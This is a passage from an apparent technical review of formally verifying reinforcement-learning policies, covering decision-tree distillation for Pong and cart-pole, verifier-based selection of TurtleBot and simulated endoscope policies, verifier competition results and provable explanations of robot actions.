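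The network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample for the tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The team used this case to find a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed the problem. After each repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses.

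For the real Atari game, they had no model of how the ball and the opponent move, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they measured its robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the action does. Measuring this for the 769-node tree took under 2.9 seconds at each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states on a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree was therefore faster to check, but this doesn't show that it plays safely, because a robust action can still be a bad one.

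Cart-pole is a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single question got a perfect score, and the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up. The proof covers only the first ten steps, from starting states close to upright, and it replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation. The team also tried to prove stability, meaning the system settles at its target, and found that neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both could earn full reward just by keeping the pole above a certain height. The team then distilled a new tree from a classical controller and proved that this tree was stable in a small region around upright, again using an approximation of the physics.

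### What happens after ten steps

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) returns to cart-pole with a verifier that can check further ahead. The verifier starts with the box of all possible starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece forward by one step, and repeats. It deliberately makes the pieces slightly too large, so a "safe" result is a proof but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

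König and colleagues checked three VIPER trees and three policies from SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. All six had close to the maximum return. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but none for 200, and one was provably safe for only 27. For two of the VIPER trees, they found actual runs that failed before step 200, so those results were not false alarms. One of the two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

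This does not contradict the 2018 proof, which covers at most ten steps, but it shows that a guarantee over ten steps can be of little use.

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand and left automatic repair to future work. König and colleagues automated it for SYMPOL trees. When the verifier finds a piece that leaves the safe region, their program traces it back ten steps, to a point where the tree may still recover. Half of the new training episodes start from such points. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without these starting points reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from training further and keeping only trees that verified at least as well. The verifier ran out of memory in most runs and proved no tree safe for all 200 steps. Average return also fell, from 496 to 423.

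The results were better on a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the initial trees provably reached the top from every starting position. After repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that did, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples. The car's state is only its position and velocity, which keeps the number of pieces manageable.

### Where the other 1 per cent lies

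The proofs so far are about trees. Suppose someone proves a tree safe, but the robot is driven by the network, which agrees with the tree on 99 per cent of visited states. A delivery robot that makes five decisions a second makes 3,000 in a ten-minute trip, and on about 30 of them the network will choose an action the proof does not cover.

If those 30 are choices between two equally good ways round a table, they do no harm, but they could also be the moments when a person is close by. Ordinary tree fitting makes the second case more likely because it chooses branches to reduce the total number of errors, so most branches cover common situations and few cover rare ones.

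Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which agreement with the network is a misleading guide to reward. In a small decision process with a horizon of 300 steps, the network earns a reward of 300. A policy that differs from the network at just one of those steps earns nothing, because the difference falls at the one state where the choice matters. Another policy differs at almost every step and earns more than 299. VIPER's weights are meant to make disagreements that lose a lot of reward less likely, but they don't rule them out.

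The 99 per cent figure also excludes every state that nobody visited, and a prover's counterexamples often lie there. In toy Pong, the counterexample near the edge of the screen was a fault in the tree that the original network did not have. Bastani and colleagues say they could not tell whether the network had other faults, so the work on the tree left the network's safety as uncertain as before.

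Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured where the trees and networks disagree. Their networks steer simulated drones that search a 20 × 20 grid for targets and message each other. With five drones, the trees matched the networks on 97.9 per cent of held-out decisions. Of the disagreements, 68 per cent occurred when a drone had at least three others in communication range, and only 7 per cent when another drone was within two cells.

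That last number is encouraging, but its significance depends on how often drones are close enough to risk a crash. Seven per cent of 2.1 per cent is about 0.15 per cent of all decisions. If drones are that close half the time, the trees are almost always right in those situations. If they are that close only 1 per cent of the time, the trees are wrong in about 15 per cent of them.

Farooq and Iqbal also give a formal bound. Let ε be the probability that the tree and the network disagree at a given step, H the number of steps, and p the probability that the tree causes an accident. Then

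probability that the network causes an accident ≤ p + H · ε.

The bound assumes that the tree and the network behave identically until they first disagree, and that the worst happens after that. With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. At 99 per cent agreement the term is still 2. Their analysis puts the trees' collision probability at 0.3 per cent, and they want it below 1 per cent. For the bound to guarantee less than 1 per cent for the networks too, the trees and networks could disagree on at most about one decision in 28,600.

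They therefore tested the networks directly in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent. The trees and networks differed more in the probability of finding all the targets, which was 43.8 per cent for the trees and 48.2 per cent for the networks. These tests are good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees under simulated conditions, but they did not require the trees. The analysis of the trees was itself partly statistical, because it used recorded flights to estimate how neighbouring drones behave.

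A bound that holds everywhere would need a proof that the tree and the network choose the same action on every relevant input. That proof requires running a verifier on the network, which the tree was meant to make unnecessary. Anyone who can do this could instead check the safety property directly on the network, as in the next case.

### Deploying the tree itself

Discarding the network after training and using the tree to control the agent, as Bastani and colleagues intended, completely removes the gap between the two. The remaining question is what is lost by giving up the network.

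Replacing a network with a tree loses very little performance on simple tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves did about as well as the networks they replaced in most environments, and the tree did better on a simulated moon landing. Trees scored much lower on two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, probably because 1,024 leaves were too few. Bastani and colleagues got within about 4 per cent of a network's score on HalfCheetah, 4,014 against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes. More leaves give the prover more work, so a tree's main advantage shrinks on tasks that need a large tree.

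Controllers with the same score can also move a machine differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced a network with a tree on a simulated inverted pendulum, and the tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes. But the network could apply any force, while the tree had a fixed set of force levels and switched rapidly between them. This does no harm in simulation, but a real motor responds with a delay and would probably vibrate and wear out faster. Trees with a linear formula at each leaf, like the stable cart-pole controller, can give smoother commands.

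Cameras are the hardest problem. Knowing whether one pixel is brighter than a threshold helps very little in locating a person, so a tree needs better inputs than pixels. The Pong tree received positions and velocities, although the network it imitated worked from images. Farooq and Iqbal's drones had only 14 raw inputs, but trees built on those inputs matched the networks on just 78.2 per cent of decisions. Reaching 97.9 per cent took 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. On a robot with a camera, a second neural network would usually have to find the objects first, and any proof about the tree would then depend on the assumption that this network detects every person.

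Large trees are hard for people to follow too. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can always trace the rules behind a single decision in a VIPER tree, but could not work through a deep tree in their head. Some researchers look for short policies from the start. *BASIL* (2025) evolves sets of rules without imitating a network. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself up, its best policy in a typical run averaged −75.1, against −94.2 for a deep Q-network (closer to zero is better).

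A tree can also handle part of a larger system. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes trees developed at the self-driving company Five to predict where other vehicles are heading. On recorded traffic from four urban locations, the trees were about as accurate as deep learning methods. A solver could also check them against stated properties. This seems a sensible use of trees, because other software has already turned the sensor data into vehicle positions. However, the car can still drive unsafely when the trees' predictions are correct.

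All of these results come from simulators or recorded data. Deploying the tree instead of the network removes the mismatch between the two, but the gap between simulation and the real world remains. A proof that spans several steps still depends on the equations of motion, and König and colleagues say that theirs holds only for a known model of the environment.

### A graph for people to read

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) combines explanations of single decisions with a picture of the whole policy. The aim is to let people see where an agent is likely to break a safety rule and fix the agent without retraining it.

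Two additional networks, trained by observing the finished agent, help explain single decisions. One estimates the future reward after an action, and the other estimates Q_risk, the expected cost of future safety violations. A person can then see, for example, that an action has a high expected reward but also a high risk. Neither network needs access to the agent's internals.

xSRL takes its picture of the policy from CAPS, the group's earlier method. CAPS records up to 500 steps of behaviour, groups similar states into clusters, and draws each cluster as a node. Arrows between nodes show the agent's actions and how likely each transition is. The user supplies simple descriptions of states, which CAPS combines into English labels for the nodes. xSRL adds the average reward and risk estimates to each node. If the agent has a separate safety policy, xSRL also marks each arrow as a task decision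 or a safety decision.

Shefin and colleagues used the graph to attack and then repair an agent in two simulated environments, Navigation 2 and Maze, where it has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They forced the agent to take harmful actions in states with high Q_risk. Doing this in half of those states cut the agent's safety score, which measures how much of an episode it spends acting safely, by about 72 per cent in Navigation 2. They then added a shield that hands control to a safety policy whenever Q_risk passes a threshold. Agents with the shield stayed much safer under the same attack. The shield relies on a learned estimate of risk, which can miss dangers, so it does not prove that the agent is safe.

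The graph is a much less accurate summary than a VIPER tree. It correctly predicted the original agent's action 63.4 per cent of the time, but only 42.8 per cent under attack and between 31.7 and 34.3 per cent for the three patched agents. The risk estimates were also rough. Shefin and colleagues say in their introduction that the error is below 33.5 per cent, but in their results only one of the five agents meets that figure, and the errors for the other four range from 43.1 to 62.8 per cent.

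### What 270 people understood

The user study split 270 participants, who were university students and people recruited online, into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanations and three patched agents. The explanations were the reward and risk numbers alone, the CAPS graph alone, and xSRL's graph with the numbers added. Each participant watched three videos of an agent in Navigation 2: succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a patch. They then said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

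| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agents | Correct answers, patched agents |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only (CAPS) | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with numbers (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph clearly helped with unpatched agents, but adding the risk numbers to it made no difference, even though unsafe agents are the ones a safety explanation most needs to clarify. For patched agents, xSRL scored 3.7 percentage points higher than the plain graph. With 90 people answering three questions per explanation, that is 10 more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. Shefin and colleagues nevertheless take the results as confirming their hypothesis that xSRL works better than either part alone.

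The study's breakdown by agent probably contains a misprint. It gives the plain graph only 40.2 per cent for one of the patched agents, against 78.9 per cent for xSRL. The 40.2 figure would change this picture if it were right, but the overall average of 73.7 per cent implies about 67.8 per cent for that agent, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 40.2 per cent.

Participants also had to say whether the vulnerable or the patched agent was safer. Averaged over the three patches, 84 per cent chose correctly with the plain graph, 81 per cent with xSRL and 70 per cent with the numbers alone. They had already seen videos of one agent failing and the other succeeding, so some could have chosen correctly without understanding the explanation.

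The study does not show whether xSRL helps people repair agents, because the participants only judged agents, while the researchers found and patched the weak points themselves. A more direct test would give developers an agent with a hidden fault and compare how often they find and fix it with and without the graph.

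## Proving which trained policies are safe: a wheeled robot and a simulated endoscope

A verifier can also check the network that drives the robot, so it doesn't matter how closely a readable copy matches it. However, most trained networks fail the check. Members of the Verona group took part in two studies that trained hundreds of policies for one task, ran a verifier on each, and kept the few that passed. The researchers call this procedure model selection. One study used a small wheeled robot and the other a simulated endoscope.

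### 780 policies that look equally good

The wheeled robot is a TurtleBot 3, a research platform about the size of a shoebox. Amir and colleagues gave it seven lidar beams, spaced 30 degrees apart across the half circle in front of it, with a range of one metre. Its network receives the seven distances plus the angle and distance to the target, but no map. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and scores three actions: driving 5 centimetres forward, turning 30 degrees left and turning 30 degrees right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Earlier work on the task used layers of 64 neurons, but the team chose 16 because accuracy was similar and verification was faster.

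The team trained the policies in Unity3D, a game engine that also serves as a robot simulator, with three algorithms. DDQN is a variant of the deep Q-network. Reinforce directly adjusts the policy towards actions that led to high returns. PPO works similarly but limits how much one update can change the policy. For each algorithm the team used 52 random seeds and kept five versions per seed, saved at different points in training, giving 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in all. Each policy had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of its training runs, so the team had no reason to prefer one to another on success rate.

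### A collision query

Number the beams 0 to 6 from left to right, so that x₃ is the reading straight ahead, and let x₇ be the angle to the target and x₈ the distance to it. All inputs run from 0 to 1, and for the lidar this is simply the distance in metres. The query for a forward collision is then:

- P: x₃ lies between 0.135 and 0.185, the other six beams read at least 0.2, x₇ can take any value, and x₈ is at least 0.2.
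- Q: "forward" scores higher than "left" and higher than "right".

The numbers come from the robot's dimensions. The lidar sits in the centre of the body, so it never reads less than 13.5 centimetres, and adding one 5-centimetre step gives 18.5. The 20-centimetre lower limit on the other beams ensures that the robot has room to turn. If the verifier returns SAT, there is an input for which the robot drives towards an obstacle when it could have turned away. Two similar queries put the near obstacle on beam 2 or beam 4, because the robot is too wide to pass something 30 degrees to the side.

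The team's queries were weaker than this because they required "forward" to win by a margin. The team set the margin separately for each algorithm, since the algorithms produce scores on different scales. It is larger than the gap between the best and second-best action in 75 per cent of sampled decisions. An UNSAT answer therefore shows that "forward" never wins by that margin when the obstacle is ahead. "Forward" could still win by less, and the robot would then drive at the obstacle.

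### How the verifier searches

The team used a verifier called Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a new implementation of the Reluplex method with its own engine for linear programming, a fast way to decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Without the ReLUs, the query would be one such set, but each ReLU adds a choice between on and off.

Marabou starts by bounding the sum that enters each ReLU. If P implies that the sum always lies between 3 and 8, that ReLU is always on, and if the sum always lies between −6 and −1, it is always off. Marabou has to try both cases only for a ReLU that could be on or off, and each case tightens the bounds on the rest of the network. When the inequalities in a branch contradict each other, the program discards that branch and everything below it. If it finds a solution that respects all the ReLUs, it has a counterexample,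 and if it discards every branch, the answer is UNSAT.

### A loop query and the sliding window

A robot that stays in place cannot drive into anything, so the team also looked for policies that get stuck. If the robot turns right and then turns left in response to what it senses, it is back where it started. Because these policies have no memory and no randomness, it will repeat the two turns forever.

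A query for this needs two copies of the network, one per step, and a rule that links their inputs, because an obstacle can't vanish between one step and the next. In general that rule is hard to write without a map. Amir and colleagues avoided the problem by making the spacing of the beams equal to the turning angle. After a right turn of 30 degrees, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. Six of the seven new readings are therefore old readings moved over by one place, and only the rightmost is new. They call this a sliding window. With t for the first step, the query is:

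- P: at both steps every beam reads at least 0.2. For i from 0 to 5, xᵢ at t+1 equals xᵢ₊₁ at t. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle changes by 1/12, since 30 degrees is a twelfth of a full turn.
- Q: "right" scores highest at t, and "left" scores highest at t+1.

(The appendix to the study misprints the equality for the beams, but the main text describes the shift correctly.)

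The same idea works for a robot that spins on the spot. A full circle takes 12 turns, so the query contains 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. Their 84 lidar readings describe only 12 directions, which makes the search much smaller than the number of readings suggests. This requires the robot to stay in place. When it drives forward, every reading changes in a way that depends on the shape of the obstacles, and the study has no multi-step query that includes driving.

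### What 4,680 queries found

Checking six properties for each of 780 policies takes 4,680 queries. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision ahead-left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision ahead-right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Right-left loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
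| Endless left spin | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Endless right spin | 56 | 120 | 30 |

In total, 752 policies violated at least one of the three collision properties, and 778 violated at least one of the six. The two policies that satisfied all six properties were both trained with PPO.

This is compatible with success rates above 96 per cent, because the robot may rarely or never meet the bad input. The answers also do not distinguish a policy with one bad input from a policy with millions. Researchers later addressed this weakness by measuring how much of the input space is unsafe.

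Collision queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes, and 12-step queries hours. About 450 of the 12-step queries (29 per cent) reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, so the low counts in the last two rows are minimums. More than half of the right-spin queries for DDQN timed out, so the true number could be far higher than 56.

The team also used the verifier to compare the five versions saved from each seed and count how often a policy satisfied one of the spin properties, then stopped satisfying it after more training. This happened 21 times for DDQN, 10 times for Reinforce and once for PPO. A proof therefore applies only to one exact set of weights, so an engineer who trains a verified policy a little longer has to verify it again.

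### Choosing between the two survivors

A policy can also pass by keeping the robot far from every obstacle, but that robot may never reach a target beside a wall. The team used Marabou to measure this trait, which they call "bravery". They set the beams so that it was safe to drive, and checked whether the policy could choose "forward" with an obstacle at a given distance straight ahead. They found the shortest such distance to the nearest centimetre by repeatedly halving the range from 0.18 to 1 metre, which takes about seven queries.

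One surviving policy could drive forward with an obstacle a little over 42 centimetres away, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 88 centimetres. Amir and colleagues prefer the first because it tends to take shorter paths. However, the first policy is only known to drive forward at 42 centimetres for at least one combination of the other inputs, and it may not do so for the rest.

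### Whether a cheaper search would have done

Gradient attacks are a common alternative to verification. They start from an input and change it in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the score of an unwanted action. They are fast and work on very large networks, but a failed attack does not rule out the existence of an input that triggers the action.

The team ran one such attack, the Basic Iterative Method, on the three collision properties for all 780 policies, with the same margins. It found 1,421 violations, while Marabou found 2,126. The attack did worst on DDQN, where it found 405 of 765 violations, followed by PPO, with 345 of 600. These misses are a bigger problem for model selection than the totals suggest. Of the 780 checks on PPO policies, 435 showed no violation under the attack, but Marabou found one in 255 of those.

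The attack was fairly weak because it took 40 steps from a single starting point in the middle of the allowed range. Attacks with many random starts usually find more violations, and on a network this small they might have closed much of the gap, but they could not have shown that the two surviving policies had no strong violations left.

### What the physical robot confirmed

Amir and colleagues then ran policies on a real TurtleBot. They report that the policies Marabou had rejected showed the unwanted behaviour, and they published a video of some of the results. They do not say how many policies they ran or how often each one failed. The test supports the claim that a real robot can encounter at least some of the counterexamples, which matters because a verifier searches for inputs without accounting for how likely they are. It is much weaker evidence that the policies that passed verification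 are safe on the real robot, and for that the researchers rely on the proofs.

In a simulated example of the right-left loop, the team freed the robot by placing an obstacle 30 degrees to its left, because that changed one reading. Later work on explanation examined which readings are enough to determine this robot's action.

### An endoscope that learns to limit contact

In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible endoscope through the colon to look for cancer. This is riskier than driving a wheeled robot around wooden blocks, because a bad movement can cause pain, bleeding or a hole in the colon wall. Many automatic systems steer towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest. This fails at sharp bends, where it leads the tip towards the inner wall until the wall fills the view.

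In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer without such a rule. They used four patient-specific models of the colon, built from public CT scans, in a simulator that computes how the tissue deforms. The endoscope's tip is a rigid capsule 36 millimetres long that moves forward at a constant 3 millimetres per second. The policy receives the camera image reduced to 16 numbers, the average brightness of each square in a 4 × 4 grid, and chooses whether to turn up, down, left or right or go straight on. The reward is 10 for reaching the end of the colon, with small penalties for touching the wall and for the distance still to go.

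The team trained some policies with ordinary PPO and others with a constrained version. The constrained version treats the task as a constrained MDP, with a cost of 1 for every time step in which the capsule touches the wall. The usual way to train on such a problem is to turn the cost limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. With J_r(π) and J_C(π) for a policy's expected total reward and cost, and d for the limit, the objective is:

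max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d ).

(The paper swaps the maximum and minimum, which does not fit its sign convention.) Suppose the limit d is 500 contact steps, a policy averages 700 and λ is 0.02. The penalty is 0.02 × 200 = 4, which cancels a large part of the 10 points for finishing. While contact stays above the limit, training raises λ and the penalty grows. Once contact falls below the limit, λ shrinks towards zero and training can again focus on the reward.

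As intended, the cost of the constrained policies fell below the limit after about 300 training episodes, while that of ordinary PPO stayed above it. Both methods reached the end of every colon. But the limit the team actually used was 500, so a policy can comply while averaging hundreds of contact steps per run. Training also only approximates the solution, and Bianchi and colleagues say that safety may not be guaranteed because the method relaxes the limit into a penalty.

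### Three policies out of 300

Corsi and colleagues wrote four properties for the verifier, one per direction. A bright region usually means the wall is close. If the top row of the grid has values between 0.8 and 1 and the other squares have values between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not choose "up". The other three properties follow the same pattern. The properties don't prescribe what the policy should do instead, because the team wanted to leave it free to find good manoeuvres.

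They trained 5,000 policies on the hardest colon, with different random starting weights, and kept the best 300 by success rate and number of collisions. They do not make clear whether they trained 5,000 policies in total or 5,000 per method, but they verified 300 per method with a tool called VeriNet. The table shows how many of each 300 violated each property.

| Method | Up | Down | Left | Right | Policies that passed all four |
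|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| Constrained PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

The constraint helped with every property, but only slightly with "right". Corsi and colleagues suggest that ordinary PPO failed so completely on "up" because that situation rarely occurred in training. In one case, changing a single square by 0.18 switched a PPO policy from a safe action to steering towards the wall.

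Only three of the constrained policies passed all four properties. Based on the separate columns, about ten should have passed if success on one property were independent of success on the others. This may be because a network has to output some action when part of the view is bright, so a policy that avoids "up" may do it by favouring "down". If this guess is right, the number of policies that pass would fall quickly as more properties are added, and a team would need to start with a large pool.

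Safety did not reduce performance here. One of the three policies that passed verification is the constrained policy from the team's navigation tests, and it took a shorter path than ordinary PPO on three of the four colons. All of this was in simulation. Corsi and colleagues name experiments on a real robot as future work, and Bianchi and colleagues mention no physical test in their summary a year later.

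### What the proofs leave open

Corsi and colleagues call their three policies "completely safe," but they proved something narrower. This is easiest to see by looking for bad policies that would also pass verification.

Each of the four properties forbids one turn in one situation. A policy that always drove the endoscope straight ahead would pass all four, since it never turns towards a bright region, but it would push the tip into the wall at the first bend. Selection by success rate removes such a policy. One that goes straight too often in front of a wall could still pass both tests, because a wall that fills the whole view satisfies none of the four preconditions.

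The TurtleBot's properties have a similar gap. Each of the three collision queries puts a near obstacle on one beam and requires at least 20 centimetres on all the others. If the robot squarely faces a flat wall 14 centimetres from its lidar, the middle beam reads 14 centimetres and the beams on either side read 14 / cos 30°, or about 16. Three beams are then under 20 centimetres, so none of the queries covers this case, and a policy could pass them all and still drive into the wall. The robot could also reach this position without breaking a rule, because one permitted step from 19 centimetres ends at 14. Once someone notices the gap, a further query would close it and would probably run in seconds.

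Gaps between ranges cause the same problem. No endoscope property covers an image in which any square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8. In a real colon, a weaker lamp or fluid on the lens could easily give a nearby wall that brightness. The proofs would still hold, but the link between a brightness of 0.8 and "close to the wall" comes only from the simulator's lighting.

Preconditions can be too wide as well as too narrow. Those for the endoscope allow every pattern in the darker squares, including chequerboards that no colon would produce. This does no harm when a policy passes, because the proof just covers more than it needs to. But a policy can fail because of an image that no camera will record. Some of the 300 failures on "up" may be of this kind, but others involve images a camera could record. When Corsi and colleagues marked where one PPO policy broke the rules on a colon model,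 many of the places were at sharp bends, where a doctor would worry. For the TurtleBot, Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, so every possible reading is relevant. That seems mostly right for seven widely spaced beams.

Motion is harder to include in a proof. A single-step property covers only one instant, so it cannot distinguish a person walking towards the robot from a post at the same distance. Proofs over time, like those for cart-pole, need a model of how the machine moves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One of its problem sets joins a drone's controller to a second network that imitates the drone's flight in two dimensions, and the tools must determine whether the controller keeps the drone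 stable within a given region. Two of the 13 tools solved all 80 problems, and the next best solved 9. Whether a proof holds for a real drone depends on how well the second network imitates it, so these proofs are subject to the reality gap, which single-step proofs avoid.

Finally, a verifier is a program and can be wrong. In the main part of the contest, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while the robot's computer rounds at every step, so their results can differ for inputs very close to a boundary. In the long term, the organisers want every UNSAT answer to come with a proof that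 a separate program can check.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The TurtleBot's network has 483 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Verifiers in 2026 can handle far larger networks, but how much larger depends on the number of inputs and how widely they may vary. The table shows the contest's results for five problem sets, with time limits of mostly a few minutes or less per problem.

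| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Lattice networks, mostly zero weights | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Object recognition for an indoor robot | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

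ACAS Xu is the closest to a robot policy. Its networks take in five numbers about two aircraft and output advice on which way to turn, and the properties cover broad ranges of those numbers. When researchers first verified these networks, some problems took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within about two minutes each. With its original layers of 64 neurons, the TurtleBot's network would have about 5,000 parameters, so its collision queries would probably be routine now. The 12-step queries are less certain to be routine, since each contains 12 copies of the network.

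The millions of parameters in the image rows overstate what has been achieved, because the properties are much narrower. Each concerns whether a slight change to a single image can alter the network's answer. The indoor robot's camera, for example, may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Nobody can yet write "a wall is close" as a simple range of pixel values and check a camera-driven policy for every image that fits. Partly for this reason, Corsi and colleagues reduced the endoscope's view to 16 numbers, but averaging over a square can hide a small fold of tissue.

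## Explaining a robot's actions with a guarantee

A verifier can also find which sensor readings were enough to make a robot act as it did. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) used Marabou to do this for a grid-world agent and for TurtleBot policies like those in the previous case. Each explanation is a set of inputs, with a proof that if they keep their values, the network must choose the same action whatever the other inputs are.

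### Inputs that force an action

An abductive explanation is a set of input features that, held at their current values, forces the network's action. For a network N, an input v with action c = N(v), and a set of features E, the condition is:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = c.

For instance, if the front beam and the angle to the target explain a left turn, the robot would have turned left whatever the other beams had measured.

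The set of all features always meets this condition but is uninformative, so researchers look for smaller sets. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes three features, each 0 or 1, and chooses between two actions. On the input (1, 1, 1), its outputs are 15 and −4, so it chooses action 1. It also chooses action 1 on (1, 1, 0) and on every input where feature 3 is 1. On (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) it chooses action 2.

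Features 1 and 2 together explain the action on (1, 1, 1), because when both are 1, feature 3 makes no difference. Neither is enough alone, so this explanation is minimal. It is not minimum, because feature 3 is enough by itself.

### Freeing one feature at a time

One verification query can check whether a set of features E explains the network's action. The precondition P fixes the features in E and leaves the rest free, and the postcondition Q is that the network chooses a different action. If the query is UNSAT, E is an explanation.

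A greedy algorithm uses such queries to find a minimal explanation. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each in turn. On the toy network it goes as follows:

1. Free feature 1 and keep 2 and 3 fixed. The possible inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both give action 1. The verifier returns UNSAT, so feature 1 stays free.
2. Free feature 2 as well, so that only feature 3 is fixed. The answer is UNSAT again, and feature 2 stays free.
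3. Free feature 3 as well. The verifier returns SAT with an input such as (1, 0, 0), so feature 3 goes back into the explanation.

The result is feature 3 alone. If the algorithm tries feature 3 first, it can free it, because (1, 1, 0) also gives action 1. But freeing feature 2 would then allow (1, 0, 0), and freeing feature 1 would allow (0, 1, 0). Both inputs change the action, so the explanation becomes features 1 and 2. The algorithm always returns a minimal explanation, but its size can depend on the order of the features. It needs one query per feature, or nine for a single TurtleBot decision.

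### Contrastive examples and hitting sets

A contrastive example is a set of features that can change the action when only they change. On (1, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 form one, because changing them gives (1, 0, 0), which leads to action 2. Features 1 and 3 form another, because changing them gives (0, 1, 0), which also changes the action.

Every explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive example. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive example would be free to vary, and changing them could change the action. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The contrastive examples {1, 3} and {2, 3} have two minimal hitting sets, {3} and {1, 2}, which are also the two minimal explanations. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that this relationship always holds, and that the minimal hitting sets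 of the explanations are in turn the minimal contrastive examples. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), the proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s theory of diagnosing faulty systems.

This duality gives a practical way to find the smallest explanation. Small contrastive examples are often easy to find, because changing one or two inputs is often enough to change a network's action. A program can list all the minimal ones and pass them to a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the smallest hitting set. This problem is NP-hard, but modern solvers can usually solve it.

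### Explaining a run of several steps

A k-step explanation shows why a robot took a series of k actions. It lists the features to fix at each step so that the network must choose those same actions. The free features can vary only in ways allowed by the transition relation, which specifies the states that can follow each state.

The simplest method explains each step separately and joins the results, but this usually fixes more features than necessary. Suppose feature 3 of the toy network never changes between steps, and the agent moves from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1), choosing action 1 both times. Feature 3 explains each action, so the joined explanation lists it twice. The second entry is redundant because fixing the feature at step 1 also fixes it at step 2.

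A TurtleBot that turns on the spot has much more of this redundancy because of the sliding window. Eight states have 72 inputs in total, but if the robot only turns between them, just 16 are independent: nine from the first state and one new beam reading after each of the seven turns.

A "one-shot" encoding avoids the redundancy by joining k copies of the network into one large network, with the transition relation as constraints between the copies. But verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The team's incremental method uses only one copy per query:

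1. Fix every feature at every step.
2. Free the features of step 1 one at a time. All the later states are still fixed, so the later actions cannot change, and each query has to check only the first action.
3. Keep what remains of step 1 fixed, and free the features of step 2. The first action is already guaranteed, so the query can take it as given. It needs the transition rule for that action and one copy of the network, to check the second action.
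4. Continue in the same way to step k.

On the toy run, step 1 leaves feature 3. Step 2 leaves nothing, because the transition rule carries the value of feature 3 forward.

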